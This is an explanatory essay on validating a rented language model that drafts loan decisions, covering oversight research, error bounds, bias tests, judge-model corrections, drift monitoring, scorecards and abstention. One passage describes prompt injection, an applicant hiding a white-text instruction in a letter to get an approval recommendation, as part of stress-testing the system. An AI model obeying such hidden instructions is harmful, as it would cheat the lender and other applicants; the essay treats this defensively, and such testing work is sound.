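PxDx was not generative, which makes the case more instructive here because its rule was very easy to explain: the procedure isn't on the list for this diagnosis. A doctor could have understood every denial and checked it against the patient's record. The speed of the denials shows that doctors weren't checking them, and a better explanation wouldn't have changed that.

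### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they don't reliably recognise bad advice and explanations don't solve this problem. He concludes that the policies therefore do harm. They let an agency adopt a flawed system because a person will supposedly correct it, and when the system fails, that person is blamed instead of those who chose it.

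Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public could then review the proposal before the system went into use.

One reply is that people in these systems do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles, among them slowing a process down, taking responsibility, justifying a decision and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. Someone who is refused a loan may want a person to listen, even if this doesn't make the decision more accurate. Crootof, Kaminski and Price still want lawmakers to specify which role the human in a system has and to give that person the means to perform it.

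Another reply is that Green's first step relies largely on experiments with amateurs doing artificial tasks, and that design can improve the results, as the note about the odd apartment did. This is a fair point about what oversight could achieve, but Green objects to policies that assume oversight already achieves it. Some laws also require more than a person's presence. The EU's rules, for example, require competence, training and authority, which makes good oversight more likely but doesn't prove that it happens.

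Green wrote about governments, but his argument applies with little change to a lender that cites its loan officers as a safeguard. If the chief risk officer approves a weak model because loan officers review every draft, their review has made its weaknesses look acceptable. The loan officers may still be worth keeping for applicants who want to contest a refusal.

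## How is a system tested when its reasoning cannot be checked?

If loan officers miss many of the model's errors, the lender needs another way to learn how often the model is wrong before anyone signs, which is the purpose of validation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 text in April 2026, divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns a model's design and assumptions. Outcomes analysis compares its outputs with actual results. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works when products, customers and markets change. The guidance does not cover generative AI, but a footnote says that a bank's own risk practices should still determine how it controls such tools.

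### What is left of the three parts

The validator of a traditional scorecard can assess its conceptual soundness by reading it. If a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 40 points, the validator can ask where that number came from and whether the data support it. With a rented language model, the validator can read only what the lender added, such as the instructions, the list of documents the model receives and the software checks. The validator might still find a problem there, such as missing instructions on how to treat a freelancer's income, but can't learn from these materials how the model weighs that income.

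The Federal Reserve text suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models when evaluating a model's theory isn't practical. A lender that rents its model can't use tools that examine the model's internals, so it has to rely on comparisons and experiments.

Outcomes analysis and monitoring still work for a language model, and validators have to rely on them more. In November 2026 the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin named after the US government's new term for AI, gave bank examiners a framework for these systems. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), validating a system once may not be enough under the framework if its outputs vary or if updates, prompts or suppliers change its behaviour.

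The framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The lender would call its system assisted underwriting, but an examiner who learned that officers confirm nearly every draft might disagree. Higher tiers may warrant more rigorous testing, but Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the OCC assigns no fixed controls to any tier. The validator therefore still has to decide how many files to test.

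### Finding a right answer to score against

To count errors, the validator needs ground truth, the correct answer to score an output against. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that ground truth may be hard to find for some new uses of generative AI. In a loan draft, the difficulty depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can look up whether the bank statements show a monthly salary of 2,400. Trained staff will usually agree on whether a recommendation follows the lending policy. But nobody knows for a year or more whether an approved applicant will repay, and if the lender refuses the loan, nobody ever learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

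A lender's repayment records can reveal bad approvals but not bad refusals, because refused applicants have no loan to repay. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would narrowly refuse and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, but no other test directly measures whether the refusals were right.

For most purposes, the lender will have to use expert labels instead. Two senior underwriters read each test file without seeing the draft and record their recommendation and main reasons, and a third settles any disagreement. The lender should also report how often the first two disagree. If they differ on 8% of files, the third underwriter overrules each of them on an average of 4%, so a model that differs from the final label on 4% of files does about as well as they do.

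The validator should decide what counts as a serious error before seeing any results, because it is tempting to reclassify an awkward error afterwards. For the lender, a serious error could be recommending refusal for someone the underwriters would approve, recommending approval for someone they would refuse, or inventing a fact that affects the recommendation.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the underwriters label 300 files and the model makes no serious error on any of them. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a model that errs occasionally can get through 300 files by luck. If its error rate is p, the probability of a clean sample of n files is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

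p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

If a test of 300 files finds no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1%. The lender handles 40,000 applications a year, so that result is consistent with about 400 serious errors annually. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, or roughly 630 applications. With 3,000 clean files, the bound falls to about 0.1%, or 40 applications. At half an hour a file, one underwriter would need 150 hours to label 300 files and 1,500 hours, most of a working year, to label 3,000.

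Running each of the 300 files ten times produces 3,000 drafts, but it doesn't justify the lower bound. If the model misreads statements from a particular bank and none of the 300 files contains one, the extra runs can't reveal the problem. The bound also becomes meaningless if the developers correct the errors they find and then test the system on the same files. They need new files, which the validator should withhold from them until the test.

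The calculation assumes that the test files are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Suppose the developers choose 300 tidy files from last spring. In live use, 5% of applications include a handwritten letter, and the model makes a serious error on a fifth of these. That is 400 errors a year, and the developers could test any number of tidy files without finding any of these errors.

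The simplest way to get a realistic sample is to run the system on live applications before launch, while officers decide without seeing its drafts. At 160 files a day, a sample of 3,000 takes 19 working days to collect. It represents applications from that period, but perhaps not from December, when more applicants may have holiday debts.

### Experiments on the file

Scoring shows how often the model is wrong but gives little information about why. The validator can investigate the causes by running experiments, which are the closest available substitute for examining the model's reasoning.

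The simplest test is to run each file 20 times without changing anything. Suppose the recommendation varies for 30 of the 300 files. If the same share varies in live use, the outcome for about 4,000 applicants a year depends partly on chance. Some may be borderline cases on which underwriters would also disagree, but the lender would still struggle to justify refusing one applicant and approving another with identical finances.

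Next, the validator changes a fact that should matter. The validator might take 200 files that the model approves and add enough debt to put each applicant over the lender's limit. If the model still approves 14 of them, it applies the limit unreliably. The 14 files may also show where the fault lies, for example if the added debt in all of them appears in a letter but not in the credit record.

When testing whether a fact that should not matter affects the recommendation, the validator has to allow for the model's randomness. Suppose the validator changes only the applicant's name in 500 files, replacing one common among native-born applicants with one common among immigrants, and the recommendation changes in 30 pairs. That alone proves little, because running identical files twice might produce 25 changes. But if chance caused the changes, about half should go each way. If 24 of the 30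 go from approval to refusal under the name common among immigrants, the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least that unfavourable to them is less than 1 in 1,000.

Changing the name is only one such test. The wording of a letter, a postcode or the shops on a bank statement can also reveal someone's origins. The validator has to vary these separately, because a model unaffected by names may still be affected by the others.

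### Checking the facts in each draft

The validator should also compare every stated fact with its source. Ordinary software can't check statements such as "the employer's letter confirms a permanent contract", so a person or another model has to.

A system can score well per fact but poorly per draft. If each draft contains 15 facts and 99.5% of them are right, the lender will send out about 3,000 wrong facts a year. If the errors occur independently, about 7% of drafts will contain at least one wrong fact.

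A draft can also mislead even when every fact in it is true. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores groundedness (whether the source documents support the answer) separately from completeness (whether the answer omits important information). A draft that quotes an applicant's income correctly but omits a missed payment would pass on groundedness and fail on completeness.

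The paper, by staff at the software company H2O.ai and the bank Wells Fargo, describes a method for validating systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents. Much of the method also applies to a loan file, which is a small collection of this kind.

### Hostile and unusual files

Sudjianto and colleagues recommend stress-testing a system with deliberately misleading inputs, topics its documents don't cover, and ordinary flaws such as spelling mistakes. The lender's validator could remove a month of bank statements, submit a letter in another language, or include two payslips that contradict each other. In these cases, the right output may be a request for more information instead of a recommendation.

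An applicant can also attack the system, for example by hiding an instruction to recommend approval in a letter, in white text that the loan officer can't see. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The validator should try many versions of the attack, but the formula for clean samples doesn't apply to the results. Even if 300 attempts fail, more than 1% of future attempts may succeed, because attackers repeat and share whatever works rather than choosing their methods at random.

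### Results by customer group

An overall error rate can hide a higher rate for one group. If 10% of the lender's applicants are freelancers, a sample of 300 files will contain about 30 of them. If those 30 files contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for freelancers is still 9.5%, or 380 of the 4,000 freelancers who apply each year. To lower that bound to 1%, the lender would need to check 300 freelancers' files and find no errors.

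Comparing error rates between groups takes even more files. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 4% of salaried applicants and 8% of freelancers. The validator needs about 550 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small test may show "no significant difference" even when the groups' error rates do differ.

Sudjianto and colleagues use stratified sampling to get enough test cases of each kind. Their software turns documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups the documents by topic and draws test cases from every group. They look for weak results by topic and by pairs of characteristics, since a system might handle applications from freelancers and joint applications well in general but fail on joint applications from freelancers.

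If the validator oversamples small groups, they have to weight each group's error rate by its share of live applications when calculating the overall rate. Suppose three groups make up 90%, 7% and 3% of applicants, and the model's error rates for them are 2%, 5% and 10%. The plain average is 5.7%, but the weighted average, which is the rate the lender will see in live use, is about 2.5%.

### Is it better than what the lender has now?

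An error rate of 5% could be better or worse than that of the lender's current process. The validator should give the same files to loan officers working without drafts and to a simpler model, such as a scorecard, and check all the results against the same labels.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could ask developers to show how much a complex model improves on simpler challengers in various scenarios. They would consider exempting a model from full explainability only if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better". A small advantage is hard to establish. If the language model errs on 5% of files and the scorecard on 5.5%, the difference is 200 applicants a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the validator would need to test each system on about 31,000 files. Testing both on the same files reduces that number. Even so, an advantage this small would hardly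 justify giving up a scorecard whose reasons anyone can read.

The international guidance for insurers that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise also includes the option of using complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The lender could use its scorecard to make the recommendation and have a person recheck any file on which the language model's output differs.

### Using a second model as the judge

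Reading thousands of drafts is slow, so many firms use a second language model as a judge. In the lender's case, the judge would receive the application and the draft and flag drafts that seem to contain a serious error. Sudjianto and colleagues object that this is circular, since the judge may be wrong about the same things as the model it assesses, and that a validator can't explain how the judge reaches its verdicts either. They prefer measures of how similar the answer's sentences are to the source's. These measures are more transparent, but they also come from neural networks, and they can rate a sentence as very similar to its opposite, so the paper's method also uses models trained to detect contradictions.

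Whatever the judge is, its mistakes distort the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two figures, which the validator gets by having people label some of the same drafts. Sensitivity is the share of faulty drafts that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound drafts that it passes. Then

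true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of drafts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimate is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Over a year, the figures look like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 1,280 | 320 | 1,600 |
| Sound drafts | 1,920 | 36,480 | 38,400 |
| All drafts | 3,200 | 36,800 | 40,000 |

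Most of the flags are false alarms because sound drafts far outnumber faulty ones. The estimate is also very sensitive to the judge's specificity. With the same 8% of drafts flagged, a specificity of 0.93 would mean a true fault rate of 1.4%, and a specificity of 0.97 would mean 6.5%. Testing the judge on 200 sound drafts would leave its specificity uncertain by about three percentage points either way, enough to cover that whole range.

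Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose people label 2,500 random drafts and find 100 faulty ones. Adding the judge's verdicts on all 40,000 drafts gives an interval of about 2.8% to 5.3% for the error rate. The human labels alone give a narrower interval, about 3.2% to 4.8%, so in this example the lender would estimate the error rate better by ignoring the judge.

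The researchers found the same in practice on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote on which of two answers is better. None of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, would have given more precise estimates than the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did improve precision. The improvement depends on the task as well as the judge, so the lender can learn little from a supplier's figures for another task.

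The judge is more useful for finding errors than for counting them. If staff read the 3,200 flagged drafts, they would find 1,280 faulty ones, compared with about 128 if they read 3,200 drafts chosen at random. They should still read some of the drafts that the judge passed, because it missed 320 faulty ones.

A firm can also choose a strict judge. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark built with the help of language models, selected judges that tended to reject borderline material when they disagreed with most human reviewers. A strict judge suits the lender if it has staff to read the extra flags, but the raw flag rate will overstate the error rate even more.

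### When the judge no longer fits the model

The correction stays valid if the number of errors changes, provided that the judge still detects faulty and sound drafts at the same rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can fail when the model under test changes. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that flags at random has a J of 0. The lender's judge has a J of 0.75. Fiedler had two judges mark two small models' answers to exam questions. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, was about equally good on both models in mathematics, with a J of 0.64 on one and 0.67 on the other, but in biology its J was 0.18 on one and 0.53 on the other. When Fiedler reused one model's calibration for both, a comparison in biology showed the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

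The lender could make the same mistake after an upgrade. Suppose the supplier's new model raises the error rate from 4% to 6%, but its drafts are so persuasive that the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.50. The judge now flags 7.7% of drafts. With the old calibration, the formula gives an estimated error rate of 3.6%, so the lender would report an improvement even though errors had risen by half.

The remedy is to have people label some of the new model's drafts. With those labels, the lender can use a method called PPI++, which Fiedler found more reliable than the older correction when judges are weak. It starts from the error rate that people found and adjusts it according to the judge:

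estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all other drafts − judge's rate on the labelled drafts)

If people find errors in 4% of the labelled drafts, and the judge flags 8% of those drafts and 8.5% of the rest, a λ of 0.4 gives an estimated error rate of 4.2% (4 + 0.4 × (8.5 − 8)). The software sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight.

A validator may also want to know which individual verdicts to trust. Sudjianto and colleagues convert each automatic score into a probability that a person would accept the draft, then apply a technique called conformal prediction. The software takes a separate set of drafts that people have labelled and calculates how much probability the method gave to each label they chose. It uses these probabilities to set a cutoff, and for each new draft, it keeps every label whose probability is above the cutoff.

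Suppose a confidence level of 90% produces a cutoff of 30%. A draft with an 85% probability of being acceptable keeps only the label "acceptable". A draft with a 60% probability of being acceptable goes to a person, because "unacceptable" has a probability of 40% and the draft keeps both labels. The 90% is an average over all drafts, so the method could be right less often for freelancers. The method also requires the labelled drafts to resemble the new ones.

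### When the supplier changes the model

Suppliers update and retire models, so the lender doesn't control the most important part of the system that the validator tested. According to PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI*, the law firm Polsinelli warns that a vendor may switch the underlying model under a contract written before anyone considered the possibility. Like the FCA, Polsinelli recommends a contractual right to notice of such changes, as well as audit rights. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* reports that state examiners may ask for records of recent platform changes even from a firm that claims to use no AI, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update.

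Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing rules often require a process for model changes without making clear what counts as a change to an AI model. The lender can settle this for itself by listing the events that trigger new tests:

- The supplier releases a new version, retires the old one or changes its settings.
- The developers edit the instructions, add a type of document or move to another company's service.
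- The lender offers a new product or accepts applicants unlike those in the test files.
- Monitoring results move outside the limits set before launch.
- A complaint reveals a kind of error that nobody had tested for.

Changing one sentence of the instructions may require only a few hundred reruns, but a new model requires the full validation, including recalibrating the judge. The lender should have a way to keep working during those tests, since the supplier may no longer offer the old model.

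The lender can detect an unannounced change to the model by running the same 50 files every morning. Suppose a file has produced an approval on 98 of the last 100 mornings and then produces three refusals in a row. With an unchanged model, this would happen about eight times in a million, so the lender should call the supplier. The validator should also keep a second set of files secret, because developers may otherwise adjust the instructions until the system gets the original 50 right.

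### Watching for drift

Performance can also decline while the model stays the same, which is called drift. This can happen when interest rates rise, more freelancers apply, or banks redesign their statements. Repayment records show such problems only after months, so the lender has to watch earlier signs, such as the approval rate for each group, the number of incorrect facts, and how often officers overrule drafts.

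The judge's flag rate is another early sign. At 800 files a week and a normal rate of 8%, the judge flags 64 drafts on average. The number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 7.7, so the lender might investigate any week with more than 87 flags, three standard deviations above normal. If the true error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, the judge would flag about 88 drafts a week, and the lender would probably notice within a few weeks. If it rose only to 5%, the judge would flag about 70, which would rarely trigger an investigation even though the lender would be making about 400 more errors a year.

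Detecting smaller changes requires averaging over longer periods and a steady supply of human labels. If underwriters label 50 randomly chosen drafts a week, they will have 2,600 after a year, more than the 2,500 in the earlier calculation. The validator also gets a current sample without organising a new project each time.

### What about cases unlike any in the test?

One objection to all these methods is that they cover only the situations somebody thought to test. Good results on salaried applicants and freelancers may not extend to someone who lives on royalties. A failure may also affect many people at once. If the government introduces a new benefit and the model misclassifies the payments as gambling winnings, every recipient could get the same wrong recommendation.

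Random sampling partly solves this problem, because it can include kinds of cases the validator didn't think of. But it will often miss rare ones. A type of file that makes up 1 in 1,000 applications, or 40 a year, has only a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 300. In a sample of 3,000 the chance is 95%, though one or two examples would be weak evidence of how well the model handles that type. A sample drawn before launch also can't include applications for benefits introduced later.

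The lender can also restrict the system to the kinds of file it has been tested on and send the rest to an officer. The international insurance guidance has a similar rule, under which a system that can't give enough confidence in unexpected conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person. This helps only if the lender can recognise an unfamiliar file. Software can easily detect a missing document or a foreign language, but a payment from a new benefit may look like any other.

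Testing a model by its results is only partly like judging a loan officer by theirs. Defenders of testing sometimes make this comparison because employers can't inspect an officer's reasoning either. But an employer can reasonably assume that an officer has a general knowledge of life, and different officers tend to make different mistakes, while a single model can repeat one mistake across 40,000 files.

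The objection is therefore strongest when one unforeseen failure would do irreparable harm. According to Greenberg Traurig, reversibility is among the factors that OCC examiners may consider. A lender that discovers after two weeks that it wrongly refused an applicant can apologise and offer the loan, although the applicant may by then have lost a flat or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. An insurer that uses a similar system to decide whether to pay for urgent surgery might discover its error too late, so even 3,000 clean files would be a weak reason to let the model's refusal stand.

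## How can the decision process be arranged so that less has to be explained?

A firm that can't accept the risk of an unforeseen failure can make the decision depend less on the language model, which also leaves less to explain. For some decisions, a firm may conclude that it shouldn't use a generative model at all.

### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that firms should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If it is wrong in one case in ten, nobody knows which ones.

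Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects the usual defense of opaque models, that they are more accurate, for data that come in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of missed payments. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more from using a model it could read, because this revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

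Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate. A longer list of inputs is also more likely to contain a mistake. If staff have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each answer, 73% of 130-answer surveys will have at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>).

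A computer can find short sets of rules like these by making the following sum as small as possible:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

Rudin admits that readable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies can't easily profit from a model anyone can copy. She therefore suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. Her weaker proposal would require firms to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, and a chief risk officer can demand that figure even without a law.

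### The case for accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London, by contrast, argues in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, that when people understand causes poorly, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation, which may itself be wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without being sure why it works, relying on evidence that patients improve. London would limit each AI system to the tasks it has been tested on.

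Rudin and London disagree less than it seems, since Rudin thinks interpretability rarely requires giving up accuracy, and London is concerned with cases where it does. But London's argument suits medicine better than lending. A trial shows whether patients got better, whereas a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. And a patient can benefit from a drug that nobody can explain, but American law entitles a refused applicant to the reasons. Rudin's argument has a gap too, because her evidence is strongest for tabular data, and a scorecard can't process text such as an employer's letter.

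Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would consider exempting clearly better models from full explainability, but only with safeguards and only if the shortfall in explainability is limited. A rented language model's shortfall is large. They also cite a much stricter rule from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, which requires a firm to treat an outside supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Read literally, that rule excludes every rented language model.

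### Letting the model read and a scorecard decide

The lender can avoid much of this dispute by splitting the work. The language model reads the documents and fills in a short form, and a scorecard uses the form to decide. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more on this invented scorecard:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a card or loan payment in the past year | 2 |
| Debt payments above 40% of income | 2 |
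| Monthly income varies by more than 30% | 1 |
| Less than one year in current job or trade | 1 |
| Five years or more in current job or trade | −1 |

An applicant with a missed payment and irregular income scores 3, so the lender refuses. Without the missed payment, the score would be 1 and the lender would approve. The refusal letter can give both as the true reasons without anyone rerunning the file, because nothing else contributed to the score. The chief risk officer can also read the whole scorecard, ask why a missed payment counts twice as much as irregular income, and have the points changed.

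The scorecard is reliable only if the facts it receives are accurate. For each fact it extracts, the model should return a value, a page number and the exact words it relied on, so that ordinary software can check that those words appear on that page. The credit record already arrives as data, so the lender doesn't need a language model to find missed payments in it.

Canada's Drug Agency has a similar preference when drug makers use AI to extract facts from patients' records. According to Mondaq's *AI-Generated RWE*, the agency advises manufacturers to keep explainable methods without AI as their main approach where these give robust results, and to be able to show that any AI extraction is reliable.

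Suppose the language model has to find three facts (income, debt payments and time in the job) and gets each right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 3% of files will contain at least one, or roughly 1,200 a year. Many of these errors won't change the outcome. Software can identify the files where one might by recalculating the score with each fact, one at a time, set to its worst value. For example, someone with ten years in the same job and no other points scores −1. Income affects two rows, so misreading it could add at most 3 points, and they would still get the loan. Staff can concentrate on files where a single misreading would change the result.

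Page references expose false statements better than omissions, because a payment the model overlooked has no page reference to check. The lender can catch some omissions with arithmetic. The opening balance on a bank statement, plus money in and minus money out, has to equal the closing balance.

The wording of the form matters as much as the checks. If the form includes the question "Is the applicant's income stable?", the language model is making the decision again. The form should instead have a field for each month's income, and the lender should define in advance whether a transfer from a partner counts as income. Extraction can also introduce discrimination even when the scorecard is neutral, for instance if the model misreads foreign payslips more often than domestic ones.

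The drawback is that the scorecard leaves out anything that isn't on it, such as a letter explaining that the applicant missed the payment while in hospital. Rudin describes the same problem in COMPAS, which doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A loan officer who can read the scorecard at least knows that the letter wasn't counted, and can make an exception and record the reason.

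The Mills Review describes research on systems that combine machine learning with rules or formal logic. These systems may help firms show how an output came about, but may be harder to build and less flexible. The lender can get part of the same benefit now with a form and a scorecard.

### Limiting the model's role and stopping it

If the lender wants the language model to do more than read, it can limit which decisions depend on the model's judgement. The Mills Review expects financial firms to automate more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls on those that are valuable or important to a customer. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing on the review by the law firm Freshfields, says that a system's autonomy will also depend on the strength of the financial firm's governance. The lender might, for example, let the model decide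 loans below £5,000, draft recommendations for loans of £5,000 to £15,000, and only summarise documents for larger loans.

Software should enforce these limits, because a busy officer may not notice that a file falls outside them.

A decision process can cap how far a model moves a result, as the Basel III rules already do for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Those models can't reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of the figure that the standard method gives. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit for complex AI models, or allowing them only for certain kinds of exposure.

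The lender could let the language model read applicants' letters and take at most one point off the score. If 3,000 applicants a year score exactly 3, the model can affect at most 3,000 outcomes and cannot cause a refusal. It could still treat people unequally by taking a point off for one applicant's excuse but not another's, so the validator would have to test these reductions for bias.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest that rules for high-impact uses could require banks to be ready to stop using a model quickly once they find a flaw. To be ready, a bank needs enough staff to work without the model, as well as a way to turn it off. If officers had to read all 160 files a day, at 15 minutes each, they would need 40 hours. Four officers have 32 hours, so the lender would fall 32 files behind every day unless it had a fifth trained officer.

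The lender should agree on stopping rules before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system going. Suppose the software normally finds a quoted passage that doesn't match its page in 1% of files, or one or two a day. A rule that halts the system at seven mismatches in a day would cause a false alarm about once every three years. Such a rule detects only sudden failures, so the lender still needs the slower checks on error rates.

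### The draft European ban in medicine manufacturing

Drug makers in Europe may face a stricter limit. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicine inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI, *Annex 22*, to their rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). For critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would permit only models that stay fixed after training and give identical outputs for identical inputs. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In less critical work, qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable.

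Unrepeatable output is a weak basis for the ban. Suzuki got identical answers from an open model by fixing the order of its arithmetic, so a manufacturer running such a model on its own server might meet the repeatability condition, but the draft would still exclude the model by name. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points to other requirements that language models would struggle to meet. For example, the test data must not have been used in training, which a manufacturer can't prove if it doesn't know what the supplier trained the model on. Drapeau thinks the ban may not survive, but these requirements could keep most language models out of critical uses even without it.

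Other parts of the draft would be useful to any firm. A model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer first has to measure how well its staff do the job. If a manufacturer tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it has to monitor that person's performance as it would any manual process, and may need someone to review every output. The lender can't reasonably claim its loan officers as a safeguard without doing something similar.

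The ban isn't in force. EMA (2026), the notes of a February meeting between the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and industry, records about 1,300 comments on the draft and a plan to publish the final text by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 instead, and the annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. In the summer the agency held a workshop on whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable. The consultation had suggested support for potentially allowing it, according to the workshop announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*. The agency asked experts how reliably safeguards can contain fabricated data, and whether for some critical decisions no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

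### Passing the hard cases to people

The draft annex also suggests that a model could mark a result "undecided" when its confidence is very low. In this approach, called abstention, the system gives no answer and passes the case to a person. The lender's officers can then spend their time on the files where the system is most likely to be wrong.

Suppose the system would make the wrong decision on 2% of all files, or 800 a year. The lender sets a confidence threshold that sends the least certain 30%, or 12,000 files, to officers, who decide them without seeing a recommendation. The system then gets 0.5% of the other 28,000 wrong, or 140 files. Suppose also that officers working alone make a mistake on 3% of files. All these rates are invented. For comparison, the middle column assumes that officers review every draft and, as in the earlier example, correct 30% of the wrong ones and introduce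 errors into 2% of the right ones.

| | System decides every file | Officers review every draft | System passes 30% to officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours a year, at 15 minutes a file | 0 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors on files that officers don't see | 800 | 0 | 140 |
| Errors on files that officers handle | 0 | 1,344 | 360 |
| Total errors | 800 | 1,344 | 500 |

The result depends largely on how well the officers judge difficult files. The system would have made 660 errors on the 12,000 files it passed to them (5.5%). If the officers are also wrong on 5.5%, the lender has spent 3,000 hours and gained nothing. Giving the officers more time could help them make fewer errors. The four of them work about 8,000 hours a year in total, enough for 40 minutes on each file.

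The lender also needs a confidence score that identifies the files the system is most likely to get wrong. In this example, the 30% of files that the system passes on contain 82.5% of its errors. If the score were useless, they would contain only 30%, and 560 errors would remain on the automated files. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. If the scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, a score with that AUC would leave roughly 230 to 270 errors on the automated files, and leaving only 140, as in this example, would take an AUC of about 0.85.

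A confidence score also needs calibration, which means that of the decisions marked 90% certain, about 90% should be right. The lender can check this on files that underwriters have labelled. If the model assigns 95% confidence to 400 of them but is right on only 348, its accuracy at that score is 87%. The lender should set the threshold by this measured accuracy, and measure it again whenever the supplier changes the model.

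The raw score is hard to trust because it measures how likely the wording is, and a false statement can have very likely wording. Drapeau gives this as one reason calibrated thresholds suit language models badly, though his article is an opinion piece rather than an empirical study. Abstention can also be unstable. In Suzuki's experiment, a model answered "Cannot determine" in only three of five identical runs.

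The lender can rely less on the score if the system also abstains for reasons that ordinary software can check. The system might send a file to an officer if two runs extract different incomes, if a bank statement doesn't add up, or if one misread fact would change the result. With a form and a scorecard, it can also abstain on a single fact, so the officer reads three pages instead of the whole file.

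Abstention has side effects. Freelancers and recent immigrants may have more unusual files and so wait longer for a decision. When the queue grows, managers will want to lower the threshold, which sends more doubtful files through automatically. The lender should therefore treat any change to the threshold as a system change that needs new tests. Because nobody looks at the 28,000 automated files, the British and European safeguards for solely automated decisions will apply to them.

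### From approving cases to monitoring a system

The Mills Review uses five levels of autonomy to describe how people's work changes as AI takes on more of a task. The last column applies these levels to the lender.

| Level | The person's role | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An officer asks the model to summarise a bank statement |
| 2 | Collaborator | The officer and the model work through the file together |
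| 3 | Consultant | The model recommends a decision and the officer guides it |
| 4 | Approver | The model prepares the decision and the letter, and the officer authorises them |
| 5 | Observer | The system decides within set limits, and staff monitor the results |

On paper, the lender's original system is at level 3, where the person makes the decision, according to the review's summary. But its officers confirm nearly every draft, which makes them closer to approvers. This matters to the chief risk officer because, according to Mondaq, the Mills Review found that the senior managers regime works effectively at levels 1 to 3, but that at levels 4 and 5 it may become harder to identify the responsible manager or to show that they took reasonable steps. Abstention moves the lender to level 5 for 28,000 files a year, so it needs evidence from continuous monitoring as well as from a test before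 launch.

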